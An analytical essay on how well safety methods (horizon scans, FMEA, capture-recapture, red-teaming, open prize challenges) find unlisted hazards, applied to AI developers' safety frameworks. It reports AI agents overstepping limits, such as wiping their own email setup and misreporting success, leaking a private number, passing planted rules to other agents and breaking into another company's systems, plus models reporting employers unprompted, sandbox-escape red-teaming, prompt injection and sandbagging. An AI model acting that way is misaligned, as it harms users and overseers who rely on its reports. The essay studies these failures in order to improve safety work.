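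Forecasters who score themselves are likely to resolve doubtful cases in their own favour. In *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?*, Hines graded 107 forecasts about the year 2025 that he and two other futurists had drawn up in the 1990s. One was that energy use per person in advanced countries would fall to 66 per cent of its 1990 level. Hines wrote in 2009 that this would not happen if present trends continued, but he graded it "on track" because energy prices were rising and he thought attitudes were changing. He may have been sincere, but an outsider would probably have given it a lower grade.

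### Predicting dates

Health services scan the horizon to learn which drugs and devices are coming, so that they can evaluate them and plan how to pay for them. England had a national centre for this, and in 2012 Packer and colleagues analysed ten years of its activity. The centre searched scientific and commercial sources and asked drug companies when they expected to apply for and receive licences.

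In *Accuracy of pharmaceutical company licensing predictions*, Doos, Ward and colleagues (2016) compared the dates companies predicted with the actual dates, counting a prediction as accurate if it was within a month. Only 26 of the 108 predicted licence dates (24 per cent) were accurate. Companies were better at predicting when they would apply for a licence, with 44 per cent accurate, perhaps because they partly control that date.

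The study's abstract wrongly states that 65.4 per cent of the predictions made in the last two years before a licence were accurate. According to the main text, 65.4 per cent is the share of all accurate predictions that came from those two years (17 of 26). The study's percentages imply that companies made 63 predictions in that period, so 27 per cent were accurate (17 of 63), compared with 20 per cent of earlier predictions (9 of 45). With so few predictions, the difference could easily be due to chance.

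Even a perfect score would not have shown an ability to find new hazards. The companies developing the drugs already knew about them, and the only open question was when the regulator would approve them. A scanner could also be the first to notice a danger and still be wrong by ten years about when it would arrive. A developer that hires forecasters with excellent records on dated questions is therefore getting a different skill from the one it needs to discover unlisted hazards.

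The drug study does suggest a way to count misses, though. The European regulator licensed 194 new drugs and new uses for drugs between 2009 and 2013, and the English centre had a company prediction for 123 of them but not for the other 71, more than a third. The centre may still have known about many of those 71, so the figure doesn't measure how many it overlooked. But researchers could at least see the gap because the regulator publishes a complete list of what it licenses, whereas nobody publishes a complete list of hazards.

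In 2004 Simpson, Packer and colleagues tried to test the centre's judgement the way doctors test a diagnostic method. They asked experts which technologies had had a large impact three to five years after the centre's prediction. The centre had flagged 71 per cent of the technologies that had a large impact, but only 14 per cent of all the technologies it flagged went on to have one. The 71 per cent figure was based on so few technologies that the true figure could have been anywhere from 36 to 92 per cent.

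A health service can tolerate many false alarms if it misses little. However, the test covered only technologies about which the centre had made a prediction, so a technology that the centre had never heard of could not count as a miss. *Closing the loop between horizon scanning and health technology assessment*, a later study by the centre's successor, has the same limitation, because it tracks topics that the successor had already found and reported to the body that assesses treatments for the health service.

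Researchers have hardly begun to check the accuracy of longer-range forecasts. In *Past speculations of future health technologies*, Doos, Packer and colleagues (2017) collected 685 technologies that 15 studies had predicted between 1986 and 2010. The predictions looked an average of 11.6 years ahead, so the predicted dates for many had passed by the time Doos and colleagues were writing. They sorted the technologies by type and purpose, but noted that the accuracy of the studies "remains to be researched".

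### A coronavirus exercise in 2016

Britain has run national foresight programmes for decades. *Anticipatory governance for newcomers* finds that they look good on paper, but that departments work separately and the administration undervalues preparation. It also criticises a heavy reliance on robust evidence, which makes unknown unknowns harder to identify. Britain's experience with one crisis exercise suggests that even a hazard supported by good evidence may get little attention.

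In February 2016 Public Health England, then the government's public health agency, ran Exercise Alice for the Department of Health. Officials and health experts met to work through an imaginary outbreak in England of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), which is caused by a coronavirus that scientists had identified in 2012. The scenario was plausible, because in 2015 a single infected traveller had started an outbreak in South Korea that led to 186 cases and 38 deaths.

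The participants sensibly asked for a plan that compared quarantine with self-isolation for people who had been near a patient, a better system for collecting data about those people, and a briefing on what South Korea had learned. The government did not release the exercise report to the public until 2021, after a doctor had campaigned for its disclosure.

Covid-19 reached Britain four years after the exercise. In its first report, *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (July 2024), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because it had planned for flu, and had paid too little attention to large-scale testing, contact tracing and isolation. It also criticised the government for failing to learn enough from earlier exercises and outbreaks.

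Before Covid-19, British officials had imagined a coronavirus epidemic but badly underestimated the hazard. They had spent a day rehearsing an epidemic of MERS, which spreads poorly outside hospitals. They had not imagined one like Covid-19, which is far harder to contain because people without symptoms can spread it. In its 2017 risk register, the government expected a new infectious disease to kill up to 100 people in Britain, far fewer than a flu pandemic.

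But a quarantine plan would have been useful against either virus. This is probably the best argument for using crisis exercises to prepare for unlisted hazards. Organisers have to choose a scenario they can already describe, but participants may discover a general weakness that would also matter in a crisis nobody has described. It's hard to say how much the Alice plans would have helped. A system built for a few hundred contacts of MERS patients would soon have been overwhelmed in 2020, but officials would at least have had something to expand.

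The Inquiry recommended bringing in red teams from outside government and the civil service to challenge the evidence, policies and advice on preparing for emergencies. It wanted to counter groupthink, because ministers had received too narrow a range of advice. Outsiders might well have asked why so many of the plans assumed flu. However, the Inquiry was judging what would have helped, and it had no comparison between governments with and without red teams to support the recommendation.

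A red team would also have done little about the actions left unfinished after Alice, unless it had the authority to ask what had happened to each one. The Inquiry addressed that problem separately, recommending that governments publish the findings of an exercise within three months and a plan of action within six.

An AI developer faces the same risk. If C had run an exercise in which a hospital received garbled orders, but C had not carried out the follow-up actions, it could no longer say that nobody had thought of the danger.

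### Two teams, two lists

Each horizon scan or crisis exercise happens once, so nobody knows what another group would have come up with. But safety analysts have sometimes had more than one team analyze the same system. If a method of finding hazards is thorough, the teams should produce similar lists.

*Is Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Reliable?* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2009) compared two groups of staff who separately analysed their hospital's use of vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that can harm patients if the dose is too high. In failure mode and effect analysis, a team divides a process into steps, asks how each step could go wrong, and scores each failure for how likely, severe and hard to detect it is. Only about 17 per cent of the failures appeared on both groups' lists. The groups also scored the failures differently, so they would have disagreed about what to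 fix first.

Some of the disagreement in such studies comes from wording. One group may write "nurse misreads the chart" where another writes "patient gets the wrong dose", and the researchers have to decide whether these are the same failure. But wording could hardly explain all of the difference, and the groups were looking at a familiar process in their own hospital.

Potts and colleagues (2014) compared two methods in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*. They held two workshops on the same day about a community clinic for patients taking drugs that prevent blood clots. One workshop used a step-by-step method adapted for healthcare and identified 72 hazards. The other used a looser method, in which participants ask a series of "what if" questions, and identified 61. Fewer than half of the hazards on either list appeared on the other.

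The researchers also compared both lists with risks the clinic already knew about from incident investigations, staff interviews and governance board discussions, and again found little overlap. This is more worrying than the disagreement between the workshops, because somebody at the clinic had already noticed those risks. Potts and colleagues, like the participants, still thought the workshops were worth holding, but concluded that neither method could be relied on alone to identify all the risks.

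In ASSURANCE, a European project that reported in 2002, seven teams analysed the same ammonia storage plant. Some ranked possible accidents by both likelihood and severity, others mainly by severity, and the two approaches could produce completely different rankings. The teams that used probabilities agreed fairly well on the order, even though their estimates of how often the same accident would happen differed greatly. A company that commissioned only one of these analyses would have received a precise-looking answer without knowing how much it depended on the choice of team.

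*Safety Hazard Identification on Construction Projects* (Carter and Smith, 2006) directly measured how many hazards builders missed. British builders describe how they will do a job safely in documents called method statements. The study compared the hazards in method statements from three projects with those the builders should have identified from existing knowledge. The method statements included at most 89.9 per cent of these hazards for a nuclear project, 72.8 per cent for a railway project, and 66.5 per cent for a project that combined railway and general construction. At most 6.7 per cent of the method statements on any project included every hazard they should have.

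These were known hazards, such as falls and electric shocks, in an industry with a long record of accidents. People who miss between a tenth and a third of the hazards their trade already understands are unlikely to do better with hazards nobody has described. The nuclear result is more encouraging and may reflect the nuclear industry's stricter habits, but it comes from only one project.

### Estimating what both teams missed

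The overlap between two lists can also help to estimate how many hazards are on neither. Biologists use the same idea, called capture-recapture, to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later catch some more. If a tenth of the new catch has marks, they infer that they marked about a tenth of all the fish in the lake.

Suppose that a system has N hazards, and that two teams look for them separately. One team finds n₁ hazards, the other finds n₂, and m hazards are on both lists. If the teams work independently, the second team should find about the same share of the first team's hazards as it finds of all hazards:

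m / n₁ ≈ n₂ / N

Rearranging this gives an estimate of the total:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose C had hired two outside teams to test its email assistant. One found 40 hazards, the other found 30, and 12 were on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12, or 100. The teams found 58 different hazards between them (40 + 30 − 12), so about 42 remain unfound. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the true total anywhere from roughly 65 to 130.

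The estimate can be applied to the hospital studies as a rough guide. If the two groups that analysed the antibiotics had lists of about the same length, an overlap of 17 per cent implies that each group found about 29 per cent of the failures and that together they found only half. For the clinic, the largest overlap consistent with the results is 30 risks, which gives an estimated total of about 146, of which the two workshops found 103. A smaller overlap would mean that the workshops missed more.

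All of this depends on the teams working independently and examining the same system, whose hazards must not change between searches. The hazards should also be about equally easy to find. Finally, somebody must match the two lists correctly. In C's case, if a strict reader accepted only eight matches instead of 12, the estimate would rise from 100 to 150.

The last assumption is almost never true. Both teams will tend to find the obvious hazards, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low. Suppose that a system has 50 easy hazards and 200 hard ones. Each team has a 60 per cent chance of finding any easy hazard and a 10 per cent chance of finding any hard one. On average they would find the following:

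| | Hazards in the system | Found by each team | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy hazards | 50 | 30 | 18 |
| Hard hazards | 200 | 20 | 2 |
| All hazards | 250 | 50 | 20 |

The estimate is 50 × 50 / 20, or 125, which is half the true total. It is too low because the same things were easy for both teams to find, although neither team did anything wrong or copied from the other.

Shared blind spots are worse, because they cannot be detected from the teams' counts. If the two teams that found 40 and 30 hazards in C's assistant both tested one copy at a time, they would miss any hazards that appear only when several copies write to each other. If there were another 100 of these, the teams' lists and the estimate of 100 would stay the same, but the true total would be 200. Adding more teams would not help if they all tested one copy at a time, although with three or more teams statisticians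 can check for some other departures from independence.

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since the early 1990s to estimate how many faults remain after several people have inspected the same document. When researchers tested the method on documents with a known number of faults, the estimates tended to be too low. Inspectors often have the same training and checklist. AI red teams could easily be in a similar position if they learn from the same published attacks or use the same language model to suggest ideas.

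The formula can also overestimate the total. If C asked one team to look only at security and the other only at mistakes by hospital staff, their lists might barely overlap even if each had found nearly everything in its area. The formula would then give a total that was far too high. If the lists had nothing in common, it would give no answer, because it would require dividing by zero. This may have happened to some extent at the blood-clot clinic, where Potts and colleagues found that how participants defined the problem considerably influenced what they identified.

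The overlap in findings is therefore better evidence that a search was incomplete than that it was complete. If two similar teams examine the same product and find few of the same hazards, many hazards probably remain unfound. Finding nearly all the same hazards could mean that the teams found almost everything or that they looked in the same places.

A developer would do better to hire teams that differ as much as possible, such as security researchers, hospital pharmacists and people who study how groups develop a common language, than two teams with the same brief. Two similar teams would give a neater estimate of the number of hazards, but it would probably be too low. The estimate from very different teams would be almost useless, but their combined list would probably be longer, and one team might ask to test two copies of the system running at once.

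## What AI developers' safety policies and red-teaming find

Developer B tested its email assistant only against a published list of known hazards. The companies that build the most capable AI models promise little more in their safety frameworks, their policies for identifying, assessing and limiting severe risks from those models.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) audited 12 safety frameworks for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. AI companies had published the frameworks after promising to do so at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Nine contained no commitment to look for previously unknown risks before releasing a model, and the other three barely addressed this.

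### How the audit scored the companies

The auditors wrote 65 criteria, mostly by adapting practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They marked each company from 0 to 100 per cent on each one. A framework that did not mention a practice got 0, one that barely acknowledged it got 10, and one that covered it moderately well but left important gaps got 50. Firm promises earned more than phrases like "we may consider". The auditors combined the marks into weighted averages for four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process.

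To get full marks for unknown risks, a company would have to commit to two dedicated searches for them before release, one by its own staff and one by outsiders. It would also have to say how much time, money and access the searchers get, what expertise they need, and why these arrangements are enough. C would want to prove much the same things in court.

Amazon scored 10 per cent, and Nvidia and the Emirati company G42 each scored 7 per cent. Amazon and G42 suggested that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and Nvidia said it might test for "emerging risks". None of the three described a process designed to find new risks.

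The median score for risk identification as a whole was 16 per cent. OpenAI came first with 32 per cent, even though it scored nothing for unknown risks. The weights explain how:

| Part of risk identification | Weight | OpenAI | Best commitments of all 12 companies combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering known risks | 40% | 63% | 63% |
| Searching for unknown risks | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| Modelling how risks lead to harm | 40% | 18% | 49% |
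| Weighted average | | 32% | 47% |

A company that copied the best commitment on every criterion would score 47 per cent, with only two of those percentage points coming from searching for unknown risks. Full marks for that search would raise its score to 65 per cent.

The search for unlisted hazards before release counts for 5 per cent of a company's overall score. The overall ranking, which runs from Anthropic at 34 per cent to Cohere at 8 per cent, is therefore almost no help in identifying which companies do this search.

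Some frameworks do better at looking for new risks after release. Meta scored 63 per cent for monitoring new risks, because it plans regular workshops on possible threats and can add new areas of risk to its assessments. However, it adds them only when a model could carry out a threat scenario from start to finish, which is a strict requirement. A search after release would also have come too late for some of the hospital patients, though it might have saved others.

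Nvidia and xAI also mention practices that resemble organised foresight. Nvidia interviews its engineers about early warning signs and commits to regular safety drills. xAI says it may survey employees about important future developments in AI. These practices could reveal a new hazard, but neither company describes them as a search for one.

Cohere's framework shows how a demand for good evidence can discourage developers from imagining new risks. It excludes the risk of AI systems acting autonomously or copying themselves, partly because studies of that risk lack mature methods and clear theories of how the harm would happen. Studies of almost any new hazard have these weaknesses at first, as Rowland and Molina's work on ozone would have in 1973.

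The engineer at C who noticed an order without units would also struggle to find the right channel in most of these policies. Only four companies scored above 25 per cent for encouraging staff to speak up, and the channels they describe are mainly for reporting breaches of company policy, which would not include an odd test result.

### What a low score means

Stelling and colleagues audited only the companies' frameworks, not what the companies do. They gave Anthropic no credit for the open-ended red-teaming it had described in a 2022 research paper, because they couldn't tell whether the company still did it. A company may also do less than it promises. xAI promised to share its evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report.

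The audit also doesn't check whether the processes companies describe are well designed. Its marks involve judgment, although several researchers reviewed them and published their reasons. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third overall and was one of the three that received any credit for unknown risks. Removing G42 wouldn't change the main finding, since the nine zeros belong to other companies.

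Companies may also have legal reasons to leave open-ended searches for risks out of their published frameworks. Under California's SB-53, a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. An open-ended search is hard to define and harder to prove complete, so a cautious lawyer might advise against promising one, even if the company's researchers do one every month.

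The audit is good evidence that these companies had not promised to look for unlisted hazards, but fairly weak evidence that they had not looked. The missing promise still matters, because outsiders can't hold a developer to a search it never promised, and the developer can stop searching without anyone noticing.

### Lists that change

OpenAI made a stronger commitment in its first policy on catastrophic risks, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). As Stelling and colleagues point out, the framework set up a dedicated workstream to add new kinds of risk as they emerged, and it described its existing categories as "almost certainly not exhaustive". Having made that commitment, OpenAI can't easily argue later that nobody knows how to write one.

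The next version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), focuses on three "Tracked Categories". The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists them as biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A capability counts as relevant only if the danger it poses is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

Asking whether a risk is plausible and measurable is a sensible way to decide which known dangers deserve expensive safeguards. But it works badly for noticing new dangers, which often sound implausible and can't be measured until someone has described them.

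The 2025 framework also has "Research Categories" for risks that OpenAI understands less well, such as models that copy themselves or deliberately do badly on tests. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* calls these categories "future-facing". OpenAI can use them to list a hazard that it can't yet assess, but only once someone has thought of that hazard.

In 2026 OpenAI added another policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet California and European Union requirements. It refers to "a variety of structured processes" for identifying large-scale risks. The sources for its assessments include outside research, expert advice, monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents. The processes could include an open-ended search, but the framework doesn't describe one, and it makes advice from outside experts optional.

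The new policy covers the same four risks that the European Code of Practice requires every signatory to examine. Its definition of the risks it covers includes "foreseeable and material" risks of severe harm, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people. C's hazard might not qualify even after someone discovered it, because the deaths happened in different hospitals over several months.

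OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. The next month, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach than its current Preparedness Framework and would revise the framework. Most of the changes it described were stronger barriers around models in training, wider monitoring of their behaviour, and more evidence that they act as intended. These measures could limit the damage from a hazard nobody has thought of, but they are not a search for such hazards.

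Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026. Stelling and colleagues note in an updated version of the audit that the new text drops the company's commitment to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic publicly explained the change at length. They scored the previous version, so Anthropic's zero for unknown risks may not apply to the new one.

The third version of Google DeepMind's framework is vaguer than the second about monitoring after release. Under the second, this monitoring would draw on attempts at misuse, continued testing and updated ideas about possible threats. The third refers only to "post-market monitoring". The company may still do everything the second version listed, but outsiders can no longer use the framework to check whether it does.

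### Open methods and closed targets

Red-teaming could make up for a narrow safety policy, because a system sometimes behaves in ways its developers didn't think to list. But whether testers notice this behavior depends on what they are looking for.

Suppose that C let its testers attack the assistant in any way they liked but paid them only for finding leaked data, fraud or dangerous advice. However inventive they were, their targets would be as limited as B's, and they would have no reason to report that an order lacked its units.

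In Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming exercise, Ganguli and colleagues had crowd workers try to get language models to produce harmful text on subjects the workers chose. They collected almost 39,000 attempts, which revealed harms ranging from offensive language to subtler kinds of unethical advice. Each worker talked to one model, so the exercise could find only problems that arise in a conversation between one person and one model.

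A company that says it has "red-teamed" a model may mean any of several things. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer and colleagues reviewed exercises by AI companies and the research literature. The exercises differed in what they examined, who took part, what resources the testers had and how the results were used, and their purpose was often vague. Feffer and colleagues accepted that companies might use red-teaming effectively in private, but argued that treating it as a cure for every possible risk verges on "security theater", meaning precautions that look reassuring and do little.

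That was two years before the newest policies, and testing has changed a lot since. But their complaint about vagueness still holds for a jury or regulator trying to judge C, who can't tell from the word "red-teaming" in a report whether the testers could have reported a surprise or whether anyone would have acted on it.

Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference. No company scored above 10 per cent for using red-teaming results to update its account of how harm could happen, so a company might fix a surprising result as an isolated bug without asking what else it implied.

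Experts already had doubts in 2023 about using red-teaming to find new hazards. *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023) summarises an online workshop held by the research institute RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Participants from universities, companies, charities, the law and government thought red-teaming was useful for assessing known risks and some medium-term ones, but they named unknown risks and chronic risks among its key limitations.

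C's hazard was unknown and also chronic, since the copies took months to shorten their messages. But the workshop produced opinions rather than measurements, and its participants were mostly thinking about an earlier generation of AI systems. They also advised governments not to build legal requirements around red-teaming alone. That advice seems wise, because a company could easily meet such a requirement with closed targets.

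Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, fault AI companies for narrowing red-teaming. The practice grew out of Prussian war games and American Cold War simulations. After intelligence failures such as Israel's in 1973, when analysts dismissed signs of an attack, some governments set up units to argue against the prevailing view. These earlier forms of red-teaming tested plans and the assumptions behind them, whereas AI companies mostly wait until a model is finished, then try to make it misbehave.

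Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to start before a company builds anything and continue until it retires the system. Early on, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all and who might suffer if the product succeeds. During design, it would ask how the system's parts might interact unexpectedly. Testing the model itself would be a separate, smaller job. The team would include lawyers, ethicists and specialists in the field where people will use the product, as well as engineers.

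Examining the whole system might have helped C. Someone testing only the model would send it messages and look for bad replies, whereas someone examining the system would follow an order from the hospital to the supplier and find another copy of the same assistant there. They could then easily ask what the two copies do when they write to each other all day.

But this is an argument by people with security experience, and they don't test whether system-level teams find more hazards than model-level ones. Broad questions also get broad answers, such as "the parts might interact unexpectedly", which is true of nearly every product, so C would still have needed a way to choose which interactions to test. Majumdar and colleagues admit that no amount of testing before release can anticipate every problem.

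### Two weeks with live agents

The most encouraging evidence for open-ended red-teaming comes from an experiment with AI agents, systems that can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents on isolated machines. The agents could send email, remember things from one day to the next, run programs and change their own instructions. They shared chat channels with their owners, other people and each other.

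Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks using the agents and trying to break them in any way they could think of. They found at least ten significant security breaches. The paper describes 11 cases in detail, along with five others that did not go as the researchers expected, mostly because the agents resisted.

In one case, someone other than its owner asked an agent to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so after some discussion it wiped its own email setup. It reported success, but the message was still on the mail provider's server, and the owner had to reinstall the software. Another agent refused to reveal a private identification number when asked for it directly, then forwarded a whole email that included it.

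The cases with several agents are more relevant to C. One agent mistook its own earlier messages in a shared channel for the work of a second copy of itself, and began posting its source code so that the two could compare. Another agent, unprompted, passed a fellow agent a set of rules that an outsider had planted. Two agents correctly rejected a fake message about their owner, but both relied on the same weak check, so their agreement added less security than it seemed to. Sharing information also helped sometimes. In one case, an agent warned another about a suspicious request, and both became more careful.

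Shapira and colleagues present their method as a good way to find "unknown unknowns". How far they succeeded depends on how broadly one describes the hazards. A decent list would have included impersonation, leaked data and hidden instructions in documents, which security specialists already knew about. But probably nobody had written down that an agent might disable its own email to protect a stranger's secret. The agent that mistook its own messages for a twin's is perhaps the best example of something new, because the mistake could not have happened without a shared channel.

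The experiment can't show how often such failures happen. Its designers wanted only to prove that serious failures were possible, which takes one example. It also can't show how many hazards remained. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an agent's owner before someone found a way. If the study had ended a little earlier, the researchers might have concluded that the agents were safe against impersonation.

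Comparing the researchers' findings wouldn't give a reliable estimate of what they missed, either, because they worked with the same agents, built on each other's ideas, and did not document every failed attempt. The software was also at an early stage. Scheduled tasks often failed to run, and most of the agents' actions began with a human prompt, so a finished product that runs on its own may behave quite differently.

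Even so, *Agents of Chaos* weakens C's excuse for testing only one copy at a time, because the researchers ran several agents together using freely available software, rented servers and volunteers. A developer that releases an agent after reading the paper can't plausibly say that testing several together is exotic, or that it had no reason to expect new kinds of failure.

C might still have missed the hazard. Its copies took months to develop their shorthand, so two weeks may have been too short to see it. The testers would also have needed to find the shorter messages worrying, and an AI researcher might have admired their efficiency instead. A hospital pharmacist would probably have asked why the units were missing.

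### Automated testers

Software can repeat a test for far longer than 20 volunteers can, which makes it attractive for slow hazards like C's. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes an AI agent that organises attacks while a person sets the overall direction. It cites a 2025 study in which Dawson and colleagues gave AI models 70 security challenges. The best models solved up to 61 per cent of them, and on difficult ones they were more than 5,000 times as efficient as human operators.

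Current models would probably do even better. But someone designed each of those challenges with a solution in mind, so the results show how well models can find a flaw that somebody already knows about, not whether they would recognise a new kind of harm.

Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, comes closer to an open-ended search. A person writes a short description of a situation. One AI model then plays the users and imitates the software tools in a long exchange with the model under test, and another model scores the record for worrying behaviour. In early trials, some models tried to report their fictional employer even for harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets. A fixed list of questions would probably miss such odd behaviour.

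What Petri finds still depends on the situations people describe and on what the scoring model looks for. C could have used it to simulate six months of drug orders between two copies in a few days. But somebody would have had to suggest that situation, and the scoring model would have had to treat a missing unit as a problem. If the same model had run and scored the test, it might have accepted the shorthand as clear.

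OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes continuous red-teaming of the systems in which the company trains and tests models. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to reach the live internet, get past security boundaries, or contact agents that are supposed to be isolated from them. The models can presumably find routes that no human tester would have thought of.

This is a demanding test, and C never tried anything like it. But the models in it try to cause outcomes that OpenAI already fears. A company that runs such tests every day assesses known hazards very thoroughly and may discover new ways for them to happen. It still needs another way to find out whether it has been worrying about the wrong outcome.

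### Acting out a changed world

Philosophers of technology have developed a different exercise, the technomoral scenario, which is a story about how a technology and people's moral views might change each other. The contraceptive pill, for example, changed what many people expected from sex and marriage, and its makers could not have learned that from clinical trials.

Google has used role-played scenarios of this kind with its engineers. *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2023) describes a programme of more than 50 workshops over two years. Participants act out roles in a fictional future and argue about what should happen, which is meant to make them notice values and assumptions in their work. Unlike red-teaming, this needs no finished system, so a team can do it while the design is still easy to change.

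There is little evidence that the workshops find hazards. Lange and colleagues helped to develop the method, and their paper explains how it works and why companies should want it. The paper doesn't compare the problems these teams identified with those found by teams that skipped the workshop, or check whether any of the imagined problems later occurred. The number of workshops shows that busy engineers will take part, but not that the exercise is useful. The workshops also aim to improve ethical discussion in general, so it would be unfair to judge them only by how many accidents they predict.

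C's staff could have role-played the process in an afternoon, with one person as a nurse, another as a pharmacist, and another as the supplier's clerk, whose job the assistant had taken over. The clerk would have had nothing to do, and somebody might have asked who now notices when an order looks strange. Nobody would have predicted the missing units from this exercise, but it would have given staff a good reason to connect two copies of the assistant and read what they wrote to each other.

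## Open calls for unlisted AI risks

C's staff could role-play the whole ordering process and still raise only the questions that occurred to them. Most of them would have trained in the same few subjects, read the same papers and wanted to launch on the same date. An open call is a cheap way to reach people a developer would never have thought to hire, such as a pharmacist who has spent years reading badly written orders.

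OpenAI has given a similar reason for asking strangers, arguing that finding hidden flaws benefits from "thousands of independent minds attacking from novel angles" (quoted in Weedon, 2025, *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*). But the people who answer a call may not be very independent. Schukraft (2023) ran a contest for the funder Open Philanthropy to find new considerations about catastrophic AI risk, and received 135 entries. In his advice to entrants, he wrote that he hoped to push a little against groupthink but expected most entries to come from people who shared the staff's worldview.

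An open call differs from a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders for examples of a failure it has already described. In OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), researchers looked for a single prompt that would make the model answer ten forbidden questions about biology and chemistry. The bounty would not have paid someone who found that GPT-5 garbled drug orders. One contest at the hacker conference DEF CON was closer to an open call. According to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, the organisers wanted flaws missing from the model card, which sets out what a model is supposed to do. B could similarly have published its list of hazards and paid for reports of any that were missing.

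### The Preparedness Challenge

For its *Preparedness Challenge*, OpenAI asked entrants to imagine that they were malicious actors with unrestricted access to its models for text, images and speech, and to describe the most unusual catastrophic misuse that was still probable. Entries were due by the end of 2023. OpenAI offered up to ten prizes of $25,000 in credits for using its models, and promised to publish novel ideas and entries. It also hoped to recruit some of the best entrants.

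OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* reports hundreds of entries in half a dozen languages. Staff graded them for technical rigour, uniqueness, clarity and the scale of the possible damage, and chose ten winners. The page gives the titles and entrants for nine of the winners, but not the entries themselves. The risks named in the titles include causing a financial crisis, crashing planes by disrupting their flight paths, and interfering with a patient's medical dosage.

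It's hard to tell from a title whether a hazard was new. At least two, ransomware and prompt injection (planting instructions in text that a model will read), were familiar in broad terms, though the winners may still have found new ways to carry them out. About 70 per cent of entrants stressed persuasion, which was already first on the list of risks that OpenAI's new Preparedness team would study. The entry form may have encouraged this, because it suggested that entrants consider the categories on that list or another one.

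OpenAI says the challenge revealed new types of risk and would help it improve its testing, but it does not say which risks or what it changed. It was already studying persuasion. By 2025, persuasion was not one of the three Tracked Categories in its safety framework, although OpenAI may handle it under other policies.

The entry about medical dosage sounds close to C's hazard, but OpenAI asked entrants what a malicious person might do. Nobody meant any harm in C's case, so an entrant who foresaw the accident would have had to answer a different question.

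### The Inverse Scaling Prize

A contest run mainly by academic and nonprofit researchers left a much better public record. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe offering prizes for tasks on which language models perform worse as they get larger. Such tasks would be worrying because companies were relying on larger models to be better.

Entrants had to submit at least 300 test examples, results from GPT-3 models of several sizes, and an explanation of why the failure mattered. The organisers then ran the tests on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting the quirks of one company's models. Paid workers reviewed samples of the winning tasks to check that people agreed with the answers marked correct.

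The contest attracted 99 entries over two rounds, and 11 won third prizes of $5,000. The organisers awarded neither the grand prize of $100,000 nor any of the five second prizes of $20,000, mainly because entrants had not shown convincingly that the failures would have serious consequences. In one winning task, the model had to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", but larger models were more likely to write "fonder". In another, larger models judged a bet by its outcome, much as people do in experiments on outcome bias.

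Other researchers had already found that larger models were more likely to repeat common misconceptions, so the general phenomenon was not new. Several of the particular failures seem to have been new, and the organisers gave credit for novelty. In hindsight, the most important was probably prompt injection, where models had to copy a sentence without obeying any command inside it. Models improved at this up to a certain size, then got worse as they became better at following instructions. McKenzie and colleagues recognised this as a major security threat to chatbots with access to private data, but it won the same $5,000 as the misquoted proverb task. Judges who require proof of serious consequences will tend to undervalue a hazard that has not yet had any.

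Some of the other failures did not persist in larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested the 11 tasks on a Google model trained with about five times as much computation as the largest in the contest. As models grew, performance fell and then recovered on six tasks, improved steadily on one, and kept getting worse on only four. Wei and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models do an easier task than the one intended. For example, when asked what a beagle is *not*, they answer "a dog", as if the "not" were missing, whereas a large enough model takes it into account.

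The recovery was often incomplete, and on several tasks the largest model did no better than the smallest. A developer may therefore have good reason to drop a submitted hazard after testing it, but it should test again on the next model because the trend can reverse in either direction. The organisers had no product to fix, but they released the winning datasets, so other researchers could check their claims in a way that the nine titles don't allow.

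### The gpt-oss-20b challenge

Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI launched its next large challenge on 5 August 2025, the same day it released gpt-oss-20b, the model being tested. Anyone can download this model and run it on an ordinary computer, so OpenAI could not have withdrawn it if an entrant had found a severe hazard. Other developers could learn from the results, and OpenAI could use them for its next model, but the challenge began too late to find hazards before gpt-oss-20b was released.

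In *Red‑Teaming Challenge*, Sculley, Marks and Howard (2025) asked for flaws that nobody had previously reported. Each team had three weeks to submit up to five findings, and ten teams would win $50,000 each. Judges scored each finding from 0 to 10 on severity, breadth, novelty, reproducibility and method. For novelty, a known flaw scored 0, a substantially new route to harm 5 and a new class of flaw 10.

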